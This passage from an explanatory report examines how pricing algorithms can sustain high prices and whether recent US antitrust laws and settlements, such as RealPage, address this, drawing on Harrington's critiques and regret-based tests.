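Hartline and colleagues go further and say that the California and New York laws and the Justice Department's case ban algorithms completely, and that the federal bill bans all communication between algorithms. The legal texts are much narrower. The learners in the theorem see only their own payoffs and share neither data nor software, so two sellers using them could comply with every measure in the table above and with the data limits in the RealPage settlement.

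The federal bill probably does not cover a seller's own sales data, though its wording leaves a little doubt. It covers nonpublic data "derived from" a competitor, and a seller's sales depend partly on its rivals' prices. But counting them as derived data would prohibit almost any firm from using its own sales to set prices, which can hardly be the bill's purpose. The theorem would be a problem for a law that required sellers' prices to be statistically independent, but none of these laws requires that.

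Hartline and colleagues recommend closer scrutiny of shared software suppliers, common price recommendations and data flows that combine competitors' sensitive information. The laws already do something close to this. They also recommend statistical tests of actual sales and legal protection for algorithms that pass, but no legislator seems to have taken up either proposal.

Data restrictions can still make it harder to compete. A seller that can see its rivals' prices can often work out what it would have earned at other prices. If it can't see them, it has to experiment, and by the bounds given earlier it may need more than 100 million rounds instead of 6 million to guarantee low calibrated regret with 19 prices. Baek and colleagues found that sellers can also drift up to the monopoly price by mistake when their demand models leave out rivals' prices. These problems matter less where prices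 are public and the law lets software use them, as the RealPage settlement and the federal bill do. The risk is greater under New York's law, which makes no exception for public rents.

The laws also do not cover most of the conduct described in the earlier sections. Q-learners that punish price cuts need no shared data, and neither does a rival that draws its prices from a fixed distribution. Pairs of identical copies of the upper confidence bound algorithm sometimes kept prices high in simulations, but they would be legal under the federal bill, even if they came from one supplier, as long as each copy learned only from its owner's sales.

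### Harrington's criticisms

Joseph Harrington, who has studied shared pricing software in the most detail, thinks existing law is inadequate. But in *The challenges of third-party pricing algorithms for competition law* (2025), he argues that the proposed remedies neglect the software's real benefits and may not prevent harm. A supplier has more data and expertise than most of its clients, so its software can match prices to demand better than they could. The supplier may also have its own reasons to recommend high prices, even if its clients neither ask for them nor know about them. Taking away competitors' data would not remove those reasons.

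Harrington (2026), in *A Data Analytics Company as the Hub in a Hub-and-Spoke Cartel*, also rejects the argument that firms would share confidential data with a supplier only if they had agreed to collude. A hotel can gain from better pricing even if none of its competitors uses the software, so it could decide independently to share its data.

He would look at how prices change as more competitors adopt the software. His theory predicts that clients with an agreement will charge more as the share of firms using the software rises, while the average price of clients without one should stay the same. A plaintiff can sometimes test this with public data before getting access to the software. The method fits existing law because it tests for an agreement, but it can't detect high prices that a supplier recommends on its own initiative. A regret test could, because it applies regardless of who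 chose the price.

It would have to be the stronger test, however. Harrington points out that useful software makes collusion easier, because a client that leaves to undercut the others also loses the software's knowledge of demand. Suppose sales in the linear market are $a - 0.9p_i + 0.6p_j$, where $a$ is 0.36 in slow rounds and 0.60 in busy ones, and each is equally common. Only the software can tell them apart. Its supplier recommends prices 40 percent above the competitive level to both sellers:

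| Demand | Competitive price | Recommended price | Best reply to a rival at the recommended price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| Busy | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.57 |

A seller that follows the recommendations earns 0.1856 a round on average. If it left and charged one price in every round, it would earn at most 0.1850, at a price of about 0.45, so it passes the weaker test of best-in-hindsight regret. But it would earn about 0.011 more by keeping the software and charging less than each recommendation, so it fails a test of calibrated regret. Vanishing best-in-hindsight regret was enough to keep prices in this market competitive when demand was the same in every round, but here, where demand varies, both clients can overcharge and still pass that test.

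### The case for restricting shared data

The best argument for the new laws is that they address the combination that economic theory suggests is most harmful, which is competitors sharing data and using a common algorithm supplier. In the model of Aleksenko and Miklos-Thal (2026), sharing data raises overall welfare when sellers design their own algorithms but lowers it when a common supplier designs them, and consumers lose more in the second case. This supports laws against software that pools competitors' data, but not a ban on all data sharing.

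Studies of real markets have also found evidence of harm. Harrington cites one that found that a supplier's pricing algorithm raised petrol prices in Germany, and another that found evidence of rents above the competitive level. A White House study put the cost to American renters at $3.8 billion in 2023, according to CalMatters' *Limit algorithms that set dynamic pricing*.

The laws are also practical. A landlord can find out whether its software uses competitors' data much more easily than it can calculate its regret, and a regulator can check this without knowing the landlord's costs. A regret audit would be nearly useless for most landlords because it requires too many rounds of data. Even the more optimistic estimate in the previous section was about 50 million rounds for ten possible prices, and a landlord that signed 10,000 leases a year would need 5,000 years to produce that many.
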